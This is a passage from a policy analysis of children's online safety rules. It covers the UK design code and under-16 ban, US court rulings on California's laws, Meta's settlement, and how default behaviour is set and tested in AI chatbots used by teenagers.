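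A year later, a larger audit, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026), found more mixed results. It collected 36,971 videos using accounts for users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. When the accounts only scrolled, exposure to harmful videos differed by age in France and Sweden. When they searched for keywords related to harm, 35% to 56% of the results were harmful, and exposure was similar across ages. The increase in exposure did not last after the accounts went back to scrolling.

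The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models labelled the videos, though the researchers first checked the models against native speakers' judgments on 300 videos. The contrast between scrolling and searching is probably more reliable. It matters for design codes because search is part of the core service, so no default protects a child who uses it. That child depends on content rules and on how well TikTok moderates its search results.

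By 2023, all four companies in Wood's first study had stopped targeting adverts at children based on profiling, which looks like one of the clearest successes of regulation. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) tested whether TikTok followed the EU's ban on such adverts. The company appears to have complied, since minors saw fewer formal adverts than adults did and the researchers found no sign of profiling in them. But most of the commercial content minors saw was promotional material outside the formal advertising system. Only some of it was labelled as advertising, and TikTok personalised it very strongly.

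Even a service built for young children can miss its purpose. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025), an audit of TikTok's separate mode for under-13s, found that 83% of its content was not directed at children. Most of that content isn't necessarily harmful, but the audit also found some inappropriate videos.

All these audits test one feature or one feed at a time. *A Necessary Evil* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same 11 teenagers, argues that testing features one at a time cannot establish whether teenagers are protected. It says platforms should have to show that a protective action took effect and lasts. Wood's second study goes further. According to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), it recommends mandatory child safety testing before companies launch high-risk services, and independent audits afterwards. This would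 cost more and slow down new products, but a regulator would no longer have to wait for a whistleblower to test them.

### Has harm fallen?

Nobody has shown that the Code has made children safer. 5Rights Foundation interprets Wood's second study as indicating that children's safety "has not yet significantly improved", even though the charity has good reason to want the Code to look successful. The charity Internet Matters (2026), which surveys families in the UK, reports that more children are having positive experiences online and more are having negative ones. Neither trend shows what would have happened without the Code.

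To find out whether the new defaults made children safer, researchers would need to compare children who got them with similar children who did not. Companies rarely keep a similar group on the old defaults. Dailymotion, for example, made its changes in the UK first and then applied them worldwide. That was good for children elsewhere, but it meant researchers could no longer use them as a comparison group for children in the UK.

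The companies can run the comparison themselves, as TikTok did with its screen time prompt, but they rarely publish the results. Wood recommended in 2024 that the UK require companies to give child safety researchers access to data, as the Digital Services Act does for the largest platforms.

In January 2026 the UK's science and technology ministry, DSIT (2026), published a review it had commissioned, which highlighted a lack of high-quality causal evidence linking digital technology to children's mental health. The review separates the average effect on all children from harm to individual children, such as exploitation or distress from bullying. DSIT says that the individual harms need urgent attention, but that the average effect remains unclear.

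If researchers cannot yet tell how much social media as a whole affects the average teenager's mental health, they are unlikely to detect the effect of a private profile. Narrower outcomes would be easier to study. For example, a company could count how many messages from strangers reach 14-year-olds before and after it changes a default.

### The under-16 ban and the new defaults at 16

The UK government has proposed a ban without waiting for better evidence. Regulations it laid before Parliament on 8 December 2026 would stop under-16s from having accounts on many social media platforms from 26 May 2027, according to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026). Both Houses still have to approve them, according to EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026). The government expects the ban to cover YouTube, X, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, Threads,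 Twitch, Discord and Pinterest.

DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) identifies Australia's ban as the model. The ban took effect on 10 December 2025 and leaves each company to assess whether it is covered, according to *Early days early insights* (2026) from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. In the UK, Ofcom will publish a list of services in May.

The ban is itself partly a design rule. It applies to services that let users see other people's content and have either an infinite feed or certain persuasive features, such as visible likes, alongside prominent ways to interact. A platform could presumably escape the ban by removing those features, which gives it a far stronger incentive to redesign than the Code does. Under-16s can still use messaging apps, music services and educational sites, where the Code will continue to set children's defaults.

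For 16- and 17-year-olds, the government chose defaults. DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), its July response to a public consultation, gives two reasons. Older teenagers should make more of their own decisions, and they should not go overnight from no social media to all of its features. The plan at that point was as follows:

| Feature | Setting at 16 and 17 |
|---|---|
| Access between midnight and 6 a.m. | Blocked by default |
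| Notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. | Muted by default |
| Autoplay | Off by default |
| Personalised feed | Off by default |
| Livestreaming and contact with strangers | Off by default, including on games |

Teenagers will be able to change these settings. The government has promised to lay the regulations before Parliament by May 2027. DCMS's December list of their contents includes the overnight curfew and autoplay but not the personalised feed. Ministers may have dropped the feed default, the one companies would probably fight hardest.

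The government considered a curfew that teenagers could not switch off, but DSIT decided that this might be unnecessary because defaults work so well. Its main evidence is an Ofcom experiment on a mock social media platform, in which 95% of participants, including teenagers aged 13 to 17, still had their default safety settings at the end. DSIT concedes that people may behave differently on a real platform. The difference may be large, because participants had no friends to reach by changing the settings, and no company was losing money while the settings stayed on. American banks, which did have money at stake, persuaded many of their heaviest overdraft users to give up a default in less than a year.

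DSIT also cites Meta's evidence that teenagers usually leave its default protections on. But Instagram users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen those settings, so this is weak evidence of what a 17-year-old will do with a setting she controls.

The government's pilot gives more support to curfews than to defaults. It assigned about 300 teenagers aged 13 to 17 to a control group or to one of three restrictions for four weeks: a limit of 15 minutes a day on each social media app, no social media apps at all, or a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. Families generally reported better sleep and concentration, though some teenagers felt isolated and some tried to get round the rules. The curfew disrupted teenagers' social lives least and often became routine within a week or two.

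These results come from interviews with families who knew which restriction they were testing. The curfew was also four hours longer than the one the government plans, and parents were involved. The pilot shows that many families can tolerate a curfew, but it does not show how many 16-year-olds will keep one they can turn off at midnight.

A company may also be free to prompt children to turn off a curfew. The Code's standard on nudge techniques would apply to a prompt to turn on a personalised feed, but probably not to a curfew prompt, because a curfew is not a privacy setting. The new regulations would have to address curfew prompts separately.

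The ban is poor evidence that the Code failed, because the government announced it before the ICO had finished its evaluation and five months after DSIT's own review found the causal research lacking. It shows that ministers no longer trust design rules alone to protect under-16s on social media, and the evidence partly supports them. Platforms have changed the settings that cost them little but have been much slower to change their recommendations. A regulator relying on design rules alone could be fairly confident that platforms would change such settings, but should not assume that they would change their recommendations or that either change would reduce harm.

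Better evidence should come in the next few years, at least about the ban. The Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, will fund independent studies of the ban's effect on the mental health of tens of thousands of teenagers. For the defaults at 16 and 17, a useful first measure would be the share of teenagers who still have the curfew on after six months, both overall and among those who used to be online most at night. The platforms will have both figures, but the government has not said they must publish them.

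## Which parts of the American versions have survived in court?

California turned much of the UK Code into a statute in 2022. Courts have so far let the state require high-privacy default settings and age estimation, but have blocked it from requiring impact assessments and from enforcing the statute's limits on profiling, data use and dark patterns. These rulings are not final because they concern only preliminary injunctions, which stop a state from enforcing a law while a lawsuit continues and depend largely on whether the challenger is likely to win.

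### California's Act and the case against it

The California legislature unanimously passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act ("the Act"), which covers businesses whose online services under-18s are likely to use. Unlike the Code, the Act carries its own penalties, up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one. A business that negligently broke one rule for 100,000 children could owe $250 million.

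NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, before the Act took effect. In September 2023, a federal district court blocked the whole Act on free speech grounds. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted most of that order but kept the block on impact assessments. The district court then blocked the whole Act again. On 12 March 2026, the same three appeal judges lifted most of the second order too. Smith (2026) gives their reasons in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*.

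The table shows the status of each part of the Act after that decision. It draws on the list in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley.

| Part of the Act | Closest standard in the UK Code | After March 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | 2 | Blocked | They make companies give opinions on harmful content |
| Ban on "materially detrimental" uses of data | 5 | Blocked | Vague |
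| Profiling off by default | 12 | Blocked | Vague |
| Limits on collecting, sharing and reusing data | 8 and 9 | Blocked | Vague |
| Ban on dark patterns | 13 | Blocked | Vague |
| Estimating age, or protecting everyone | 3 | Enforceable | NetChoice had not shown enough unconstitutional applications |
| High-privacy default settings | 7 | Enforceable | Only the order against the whole Act had blocked them |
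| Clear explanations, tracking signals and tools for reporting concerns | 4, 10, 11 and 15 | Enforceable | Only the order against the whole Act had blocked them |

### Why it is hard to attack a whole law

NetChoice brought a *facial challenge*, which asks a court to block a law in all or most of its applications. A company can instead bring an *as-applied challenge*, which argues only that the state may not enforce the law against that company. A successful facial challenge blocks more of the law, but it is much harder to win. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the challenger has to work out everything the law covers and then show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones.

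Suppose the Act covers 1,000 services, of which 300 are social networks, video apps and news sites. Even if NetChoice showed that a rule burdened the speech of all 300, it would still have to address the other 700. California's examples of these other services included Lyft, Ticketmaster and Venmo, and Smith found that NetChoice had not squarely addressed them. The judges accepted that surveying so much of the internet might be "unrealistic". But NetChoice had chosen to attack the whole law, and could have brought a narrower case about its own members.

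NetChoice's broadest argument was that nobody could apply the phrase "likely to be accessed by children" without judging a service's content, which made the entire Act a content-based regulation of speech. The district court had agreed. If that reasoning had stood, it would have threatened every American law that borrowed the phrase from Britain.

The appeal judges rejected it because any one of the Act's six signs that children are likely to use a service is enough. Two depend on how many children are in the audience, which companies often know already. Others, such as cartoons, celebrities and adverts marketed to children, may require someone to look at the content. A payment app could therefore fall under the Act on its audience figures alone. A state that wanted a safer definition could presumably keep the audience tests and drop the signs that involve content.

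California's win here was limited. The judges decided that NetChoice had not shown what the Act does beyond YouTube, but they did not decide that the Act is constitutional when the state applies it to YouTube.

### Impact assessments and compelled opinions

The duty to write impact assessments did not survive a facial challenge because it raised the same problem for every company. Before offering a new service or feature that children were likely to use, a company had to write a report on how its data practices might harm them and plan how to reduce the risks.

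California argued that this duty concerned data rather than content. But the Act required companies to consider factors including harmful material, algorithms and autoplay. A video app therefore had to decide whether its videos might harm children and put its opinion in writing for the state. In 2024 the judges held that the duty probably violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them.

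Losing the impact assessment requirement is a large setback for anyone who wants to copy the British approach, since the ICO's fines against MediaLab and Reddit both rested partly on missing assessments. California might be able to require a narrower report, for example on how long a company keeps children's location data and who can see it. The judges objected to the listed factors that called for a view on content, so a report without them would at least be easier to defend.

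### Why "materially detrimental" was too vague

The Act barred companies from using a child's data in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. Under the Constitution, a law must give ordinary people a fair chance to understand what it forbids and must not let officials enforce it as they please. Courts apply this test more strictly when a law affects speech.

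California said the words had a plain meaning, and gave examples such as using a child's data to put her in touch with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. Smith replied that these cases were extreme, and that the Act did not make clear how to treat the hard ones, which were lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. If a company sends a 15-year-old a notification at 11 p.m., she may lose half an hour's sleep, and neither the company nor the attorney general could tell from the Act whether that was "material".

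The words "a child" made the problem worse because the judges read them to mean any single child. A service with millions of young users might therefore break the law when one of them reacted badly to a design that suited the rest. The phrase "reason to know" did not help, because a company cannot know that it is causing a material detriment until it knows what counts as one.

The judges blocked the ban on dark patterns for the same reason. The Act banned using dark patterns to obtain unnecessary data from children, to make them give up privacy protections, or to lead them into anything "materially detrimental". The judges objected to the last phrase but blocked the whole ban. The Code's standard on nudges covers only unnecessary data and weaker privacy, so an American ban limited to those two things would avoid most of what the judges criticized.

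### Why a family-law test fails for millions of children

The Act let companies depart from several data rules if they could show a compelling reason that doing so was in "the best interests of children". California argued that this phrase was clear because family courts use it to decide child custody.

A family judge hears evidence about one child, including her parents, her school and perhaps her own wishes. California's courts avoid fixed rules in these cases because the right answer depends heavily on the facts. A company choosing a default has to decide in advance, without those facts, for every child who may use its service. Personalised recommendations, for example, might help a lonely 17-year-old find people who share his illness, but they might also lead a 12-year-old from recipes to videos about extreme dieting. A judge could decide differently for each child, but a company has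 to choose one starting point for both, or at least for everyone of the same age, and the family-court test provides no way to weigh one child's interests against the other's.

The judges' reasoning is convincing, but it applies more to the exceptions than to the rules. The basic rule on profiling was fairly clear. Companies had to leave it off by default unless a feature the child was knowingly using needed it. The "best interests" test applied only when a company wanted to profile children beyond that. A legislature could delete this exception, which would make the rule clearer and stricter. The district court had found that NetChoice's free speech challenge to the data and dark-pattern rules would probably fail, and it blocked them only for vagueness. California may therefore be able to save much of this part of the Act by rewriting it.

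The same phrase has caused less trouble in Britain, partly because the ICO publishes examples of what it means and cannot fine a company just for departing from the Code. California put the phrase in a statute with penalties for each child and published no comparable explanation.

### Age estimation and high-privacy defaults

The Act's rule on age closely follows Standard 3 of the Code. The district court had assumed that this meant collecting sensitive information and deciding which content suited each age. Smith found neither assumption justified. The rule does not mention restricting content, California had offered evidence of methods that need no extra data, and a company can avoid estimating ages altogether by protecting all its users. (EPIC's model bill relies on much the same idea.)

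Under the rule on age, how certain a company must be of a user's age depends on the risks of its "data management practices". The same phrase appears in the blocked rule on impact assessments, where it includes the listed factors about content. If it means the same thing in the rule on age, a company might have to judge content to decide how carefully to check ages. The judges told the district court to consider this problem.

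The requirement for high-privacy defaults fared better, since NetChoice did not challenge it separately in this appeal. It is not entirely clear either. The Act does not define "a high level of privacy" as precisely as the Code does, and it lets a company choose a different setting for a compelling reason in the best interests of children, a phrase the judges found too vague elsewhere. But a company that starts children on its most private settings never needs the exception, so this rule is easier to follow than a ban on harming their well-being.

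### What went back to the district court

The ruling sent three matters back: what the Act and its age rule cover, which needs a fuller record; NetChoice's remaining claims; and a dispute about a grace period. The grace period dispute could undo everything California has won so far.

The original Act gave a company a 90-day grace period to fix a violation after a warning. The grace period depended on the impact assessments, so the Ninth Circuit blocked it along with them. Under California law, the rest of the Act can survive only if the legislature would have passed it without the missing part. The district court thought it would not have, because the bill passed only after legislators added the grace period. Smith pointed out that the same rounds of amendment changed much else, including the rules on age and dark patterns, so the timing proved little. The judges left the question open. If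 the district court again finds that the grace period was essential, the high-privacy defaults will be struck down too, even though nobody has shown anything wrong with them.

Cooley advised companies not to wait to prepare for the rules California may now enforce and for as-applied challenges of their own.

### California's law on addictive feeds

California's second law, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), passed in 2024 and has done better in court, probably because it names particular features. Without a parent's consent, a company may not give an "addictive feed" to a user it knows is a minor. The law defines this as a feed that uses information about the user or their device to select or rank other users' posts. The exceptions include search results and posts from accounts the user has asked to see. From 1 January 2027, companies must apply the rules to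 everyone they have not reasonably determined to be an adult.

NetChoice challenged this law too. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), which has almost the same name as the other case, the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that "addictive feed" was too vague. The word "addictive" is loaded, but an engineer can read the definition and tell whether a feed fits it, which isn't possible with "materially detrimental".

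The judges then reached opposite results on two default settings:

- They allowed a rule that minors' accounts start in private mode, so that only people connected to a child can see her posts. This rule applies whatever the posts say, so California had to meet only a moderate test, known as intermediate scrutiny.
- They blocked a rule that hid the number of likes and shares on posts in a minor's feed. They treated it as a restriction on content, which meant that California had to show there was no less restrictive way to protect children's mental health.

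California failed the second test because it could have encouraged websites to offer voluntary filters, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*. EPIC infers that children, not parents, would control such filters. Children would then have to turn on the protection themselves instead of getting it by default. Evidence from parental controls and screen time reminders suggests that few would do so, which means a court looking for the least restrictive option may favor the least effective kind of protection.

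NetChoice also lost its facial challenge to the feed rules, again because it had not shown how they applied across the internet. Meta, TikTok and YouTube responded by suing separately, with details of how their own feeds work. In August 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026) denied their requests to block the rules while their suits proceed.

Each company argued that its feed expressed a message, roughly that the user would find these posts interesting. Judge Davila answered that the companies were using software to predict what would keep each person engaged, not deciding what was interesting, and that the result was "merely a mirror" of the user's own perceived interests. The companies replied that employees design the systems and choose their goals, but Davila did not think this made the feeds expressive. He contrasted personalisation with content moderation,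 which can express values. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his example that when a platform promotes cat videos, it is not because its executives think cats are good.

The Upper Tribunal in Britain used similar reasoning the same year, when it found that TikTok did not deliver videos for an artistic purpose because its system had no concept of art. Both rulings depend on the feed being indifferent to what a video means. A company might weaken that point by building more of its own judgments into the ranking, for example by promoting educational videos. The Ninth Circuit has said that some personalised feeds may be expressive and that the answer depends on the facts of each one. (None of these rulings decides whether text that a chatbot writes is speech.)

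The companies have appealed. The judge refused to block the feed rules during the appeal because the companies had not shown that complying would cause irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

### How other states have drafted their laws

Maryland's 2024 law keeps the phrase "best interests of children" but defines it. A company acts against those interests if its design or data use benefits the company to children's detriment and leads to a listed harm, such as reasonably foreseeable and material financial harm or severe psychological harm. This addresses part of the Ninth Circuit's objection, since losing a little sleep is unlikely to count as severe harm. But Maryland also kept impact assessments, the part of California's Act that has fared worst in court, and NetChoice has sued in Maryland as well.

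Vermont's 2025 law drops the phrase. It requires companies to avoid causing certain outcomes, including reasonably foreseeable compulsive use and emotional distress. It also lists specific default settings. For example, by default, adults cannot message a minor unless she has approved them, and push notifications are off. An inspector could check these defaults with a test account. The duty about emotional distress is closer to the language that failed in California, even though Vermont defines the term.

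Nebraska's law, also from 2025, names features such as infinite scroll, and South Carolina took a similar approach in 2026. NetChoice has challenged South Carolina's law too. None of these four states is in the Ninth Circuit, so their courts may draw on the California decisions but do not have to follow them.

Naming specific features solves the vagueness problem, but a company can get around the law by replacing infinite scroll with a feature that the legislature did not think of and that keeps children watching just as long. A broad duty would cover the replacement, but California's version was hard to understand because it was so broad. The wording also has to avoid singling out particular information, which is why California's rule on like counts lost in court even though it was clear enough.

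### What Meta agreed to

The states that settled with Meta in August 2026 had accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children. The trial had started on 18 August, according to the California Attorney General's Office. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that the agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, and that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The court entered the agreement as a binding judgment on 26 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

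Besides the two-hour daily limit, overnight block and independent audits described earlier, Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default, limit notifications during school hours and at night, and improve its age checks. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jackson that the deal turns autoplay off by default, but earlier press reports said it would stay on until a teenager turned it off.

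Most terms of Meta's settlement with state attorneys general last ten years, according to the company. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* reports that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, but owes about $5.3 billion of that only if Google and TikTok adopt similar time limits, overnight blocks and age checks. Meta has publicly urged both rivals to do so. If they did, Meta would pay billions more, but its competitors would also have to limit teenagers' time.

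### Could a statute require the same defaults?

*The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (Kosseff, 2026) argues that the states used a lawsuit to obtain restrictions on speech that they could not have imposed by law. Kosseff calls this "jawboning", meaning government pressure on a company to limit speech. Meta had warned that it might face liability of up to $1.4 trillion, so he doubts that its consent was voluntary. He also thinks Meta should not be able to give up its users' rights along with its own.

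SB 976 offers a way to test part of this argument, because it contains rules similar to several of the settlement's defaults.

| Subject | Default in the settlement | Closest default in SB 976 | Result for SB 976 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours on Instagram and Facebook combined | One hour of the personalised feed | Davila refused to block it |
| Night-time | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. | No access or notifications during certain hours | Davila blocked it in 2024, and California did not appeal |
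| Like counts | Hidden | Hidden | The Ninth Circuit blocked it |
| Main feed | Personalised, with another feed available | Not personalised | Davila refused to block it |

Kosseff is right about like counts, his own example, and the table partly supports him on the overnight block. His argument looks weaker for daily limits, at least while the companies' appeal is pending. He also objects to terms outside the table. The settlement requires Meta to reduce teenagers' exposure to "age inappropriate content", including gambling and "risky stunts". A statute requiring this would face the same objections as California's impact assessments, or stronger ones.

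The table also shows that the states obtained by agreement two defaults that judges had blocked in California, but not the non-personalised feed that a judge had allowed three weeks earlier. Meta presumably gave up less revenue by hiding like counts than it would have by turning off its recommendations. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that leaving the non-personalised feed as an option rather than the default was a missed opportunity, since few users change their defaults. She also doubts that a chronological feed is a good alternative, because users dislike it, and would rather let them choose the topics and people they see. Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the settlement also leaves out infinite scroll.

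Ruane, who shares some of the free speech concerns, thinks the constitutional questions about the settlement are largely closed. Courts review a statute when someone sues to block it, but Meta has agreed not to fight these terms, and it is unclear whether a teenager who objects could sue. States can therefore use such a settlement to set defaults without proving that they could have required them by law. This works only against a company with enough to lose at trial, and the settlement binds only that company. TikTok and YouTube, which have signed nothing similar, are still fighting California over their feeds.

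## What is a default in a general-purpose AI model?

The defaults in Meta's settlement, such as hidden like counts and an overnight block, are app features that the company can switch on or off. Chatbots have switches like these too, but a chatbot affects a teenager mostly through what it says, which no single switch controls. If a 15-year-old writes that she has nobody else to talk to, a chatbot might suggest calling a cousin or promise that it will always be there for her. Whichever reply it tends to give without special instructions is also a default.

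An AI product has two kinds of default. A *product setting* is a switch or menu that might control whether the chatbot remembers past conversations, whether the company may train new models on them, whether the app sends notifications, or which of the user's other accounts it can open. A *behavioral default* is what a model tends to say or do when neither the user nor the deployer (a business that builds a product on another company's model) has told it otherwise. Behavioral defaults include the model's tone, how readily it agrees, whether it ends every answer with a question, and whether it will play a character.

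### The switches

Product settings look much like the ones the Code already governs. The table shows some of the settings in ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version of its chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds, launched in August 2026. Its sources are OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) and *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, a critical review by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of the charity Common Sense Media.

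| Setting | Starting state | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| "Reduce sensitive content" | On | Not the teenager |
| Memory and chat history | On | A parent with a linked account can turn them off |
| Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode | No hours set | The teenager or a linked parent |
| Quiet Hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT | No hours set | A linked parent |
| Alerts to parents about dangerous chats | None | A parent has to link an account first |

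Only the first of these settings protects a teenager without anyone having to act. The parental settings are end-user tools, and Wood's research on social media suggests that few families will use them.

Companies have set different defaults for training on users' conversations. In 2025, OpenAI trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out. Google saved adults' conversations with its chatbot, Gemini, by default, but under-18s had to turn saving on. That August, Anthropic asked users of its chatbot, Claude, whether it could train on their chats, using a screen with the permission already switched on. Claude is for adults only. Under the Code, a service that children were likely to use could not present the choice that way.

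Memory involves both kinds of default. A switch determines whether the model can draw on earlier conversations, but how it uses them depends on its behavior. OpenAI added guidance on this in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the guidance as saying that the model should adapt to the user's history, silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralizing or revealing private information. This probably makes conversation better, but it also makes the profiling harder to notice. A girl whose video feed fills up with skateboarding can guess that the app has been keeping track, but she may not realize that a chatbot's advice about school reflects what she told it about her parents' divorce.

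### How a behavioral default arises

Someone at a video company decides that new profiles will start private. A behavioral default may have no such author.

A language model first learns to continue any text. The developer then trains it to play the assistant in conversations, and trains it further to behave as the developer wants. OpenAI publishes a description of the behavior it wants, called a *model specification*. Its *Model Spec* (2025) says that the company trains its models to align to those principles. Training instills the principles only indirectly, because the developer rewards some replies over others and the model generalizes from them, sometimes in ways nobody intended.

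OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that the newest version repeats this caveat. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against their developers' specifications and found systematic inconsistencies. A specification is therefore good evidence of what a company intends but weaker evidence of how its model behaves.

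A model receives further instructions after training. OpenAI can add a message before anything the user writes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company made one model's default personality more conversational by updating this kind of message. A deployer adds its own *system prompt*, such as "You are a patient maths tutor." The user's settings, which in ChatGPT include warmth and use of emoji, come next, followed by the user's request.

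The user normally sees only the last two. If a chatbot flatters her, she cannot tell whether the flattery comes from training, OpenAI's instructions or the deployer's instructions.

### Fixed rules and adjustable defaults

When these instructions conflict, the model needs a way to choose between them. In an explanation published in March 2026, OpenAI describes "a relatively small set of non-overridable rules alongside a larger set of defaults". Each instruction has one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. The third level is named after deployers, whom OpenAI calls "developers".

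| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or an added message | OpenAI |
| Developer | The deployer, or a default in the Model Spec | OpenAI; the deployer can also replace a default |
| User | The user, or a default in the Model Spec | OpenAI or the deployer; the user can also replace a default |
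| Guideline | A default in the Model Spec | Anyone above, even without saying so |

These levels come from the October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI has since updated several times. Mowshowitz compared the largest revision, from 29 October 2026, with the older text and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse because a fixed rule overrides the request. If a user explicitly asks the model to insult him for fun, the request overrides a default against abuse. Context can override a guideline even without an explicit request. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

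OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at this lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic. That suits an adult who wants the model to talk like a pirate. It suits a lonely teenager less well, because she may write to the model more and more affectionately and get more affection back without ever deciding to change its behavior. The way a person talks can override a guideline, whereas a privacy default stays the same until somebody changes the setting.

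Anthropic relies less on rules. Its equivalent document, a constitution for Claude, contains a few "hard constraints" on especially high-stakes behavior. For most other behavior, the company explains its reasons and wants the model to apply "broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". Deployers and users can adjust many of these defaults within limits Anthropic sets.

Anthropic argues that models, like people, can apply a rigid rule badly in an unforeseen situation. That seems right, particularly for a conversation with someone in distress. But Anthropic concedes that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". Inspectors need those qualities. They can check whether a model ever claims to be human much more easily than whether it has shown good judgment.

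OpenAI has moved somewhat in the same direction. Its October 2026 revision organizes the Model Spec around five values, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change by saying that models must "exercise good judgment" in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision also drops most of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz still sees the Model Spec as a set of rules for action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the gap may have widened. He objects to treating the deleted material as only style, because it included whole sections on loving humanity and being curious that had been user-level defaults. The deletion also makes tone harder to regulate, because OpenAI now publishes fewer statements about tone that an outsider could hold it to.

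A developer can also change which rules are fixed and which are adjustable. In the same revision, OpenAI moved a rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level down to user level, and nobody outside the company had to approve the change.

### One request in two apps

Suppose two companies build apps on the same OpenAI model. The first is a homework app whose system prompt reads "You are a friendly maths tutor for secondary school pupils." The second is a companion app whose prompt tells the model to be Alex, who is warm and flirtatious and always wants to hear about the user's day. A 15-year-old asks each app, "Will you be my boyfriend?"

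The homework app's prompt does not mention romance. But the Model Spec tells models to respect the implied intent of a higher-level instruction as well as its wording, and a company that asked for a maths tutor plainly did not want the model to act as a boyfriend. The model should decline and perhaps return to the maths. If she asks again, it should still decline, because the deployer's instruction outranks hers.

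In the companion app, the deployer has asked for this behavior and the user wants it. The reserve the model would show without instructions therefore has little effect, and only the root and system rules can restrain it. One such rule is a root-level section on respecting "real-world ties", which OpenAI added in October 2025. It discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when the user sees the model as a companion. An adult could therefore expect Alex to flirt, but Alex should not tell him that his friends don't really understand him.

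The girl's age ought to end the role-play, but the model may not have that information. OpenAI estimates ages in ChatGPT, its own product. In an app built by someone else, the model cannot even determine whether there is a user separate from the deployer, according to the Model Spec. Unless the girl mentions her age or the app passes it on, the model has little basis for treating her differently from an adult. Much then depends on the deployer, which must also follow OpenAI's usage policies.

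OpenAI gives deployers "broad latitude" on the theory that those who restrict their users too much will lose business. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that an app will be too strict, but not to the worry that it will be too permissive, because a companion app that makes its users more attached may well gain business. OpenAI promises to disclose significant changes to behavior in its own consumer products, but only encourages deployers to do the same. A deployer that finds the root rules inconvenient can also switch to a model with open weights, which it can download, retrain and run itself.

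### The under-18 version

If the girl made the same request in ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's rules for minors should apply. The company added these to the Model Spec in December 2025, and the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. They require extra care with several subjects, which OpenAI lists as:

- self-harm and suicide;
- romantic or sexualized role-play;
- graphic or explicit content;
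- dangerous activities and substances;
- body image and disordered eating;
- requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior.

OpenAI tightened the rules on relationships in August 2026. With a user under 18, the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or suggest that it is conscious, is physically present or has feelings for the user. It also should not engage in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if the role-play is not graphic.

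These rules go further than most of the Code's standards because they change the behavioral default itself. The Code lets a 14-year-old turn on recommendations, but OpenAI does not intend to let her have the model act as her boyfriend.

The Youth AI Safety Institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to teenagers. Classifiers are programs that sort messages, for example by whether they mention self-harm. ChatGPT for Teens is not a separate model, so most of the difference between the adult and teenage versions comes from these additions rather than from different training.

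The Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. It rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals the Institute thought were warranted. It also still responded as a friend would when teenagers treated it as a person. More than a dozen new accounts with linked parents produced no alerts, even after the testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced alerts.

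Study mode was easy to avoid. Users could click a new button to see the answer, and a teenager could leave the Study Hours her parents had set by deleting the tag "@study" from her message.

The Institute calls the launch a natural experiment and reports that some protections got worse afterwards. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI updates its models often and any other change in August would also affect the results. The failures found after the launch don't depend on the comparison, so the "before" figures aren't needed to judge whether ChatGPT protects teenagers now. The Institute receives some of its funding from companies whose products it reviews, though it says they have no control over the results.

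### Who gets the under-18 version

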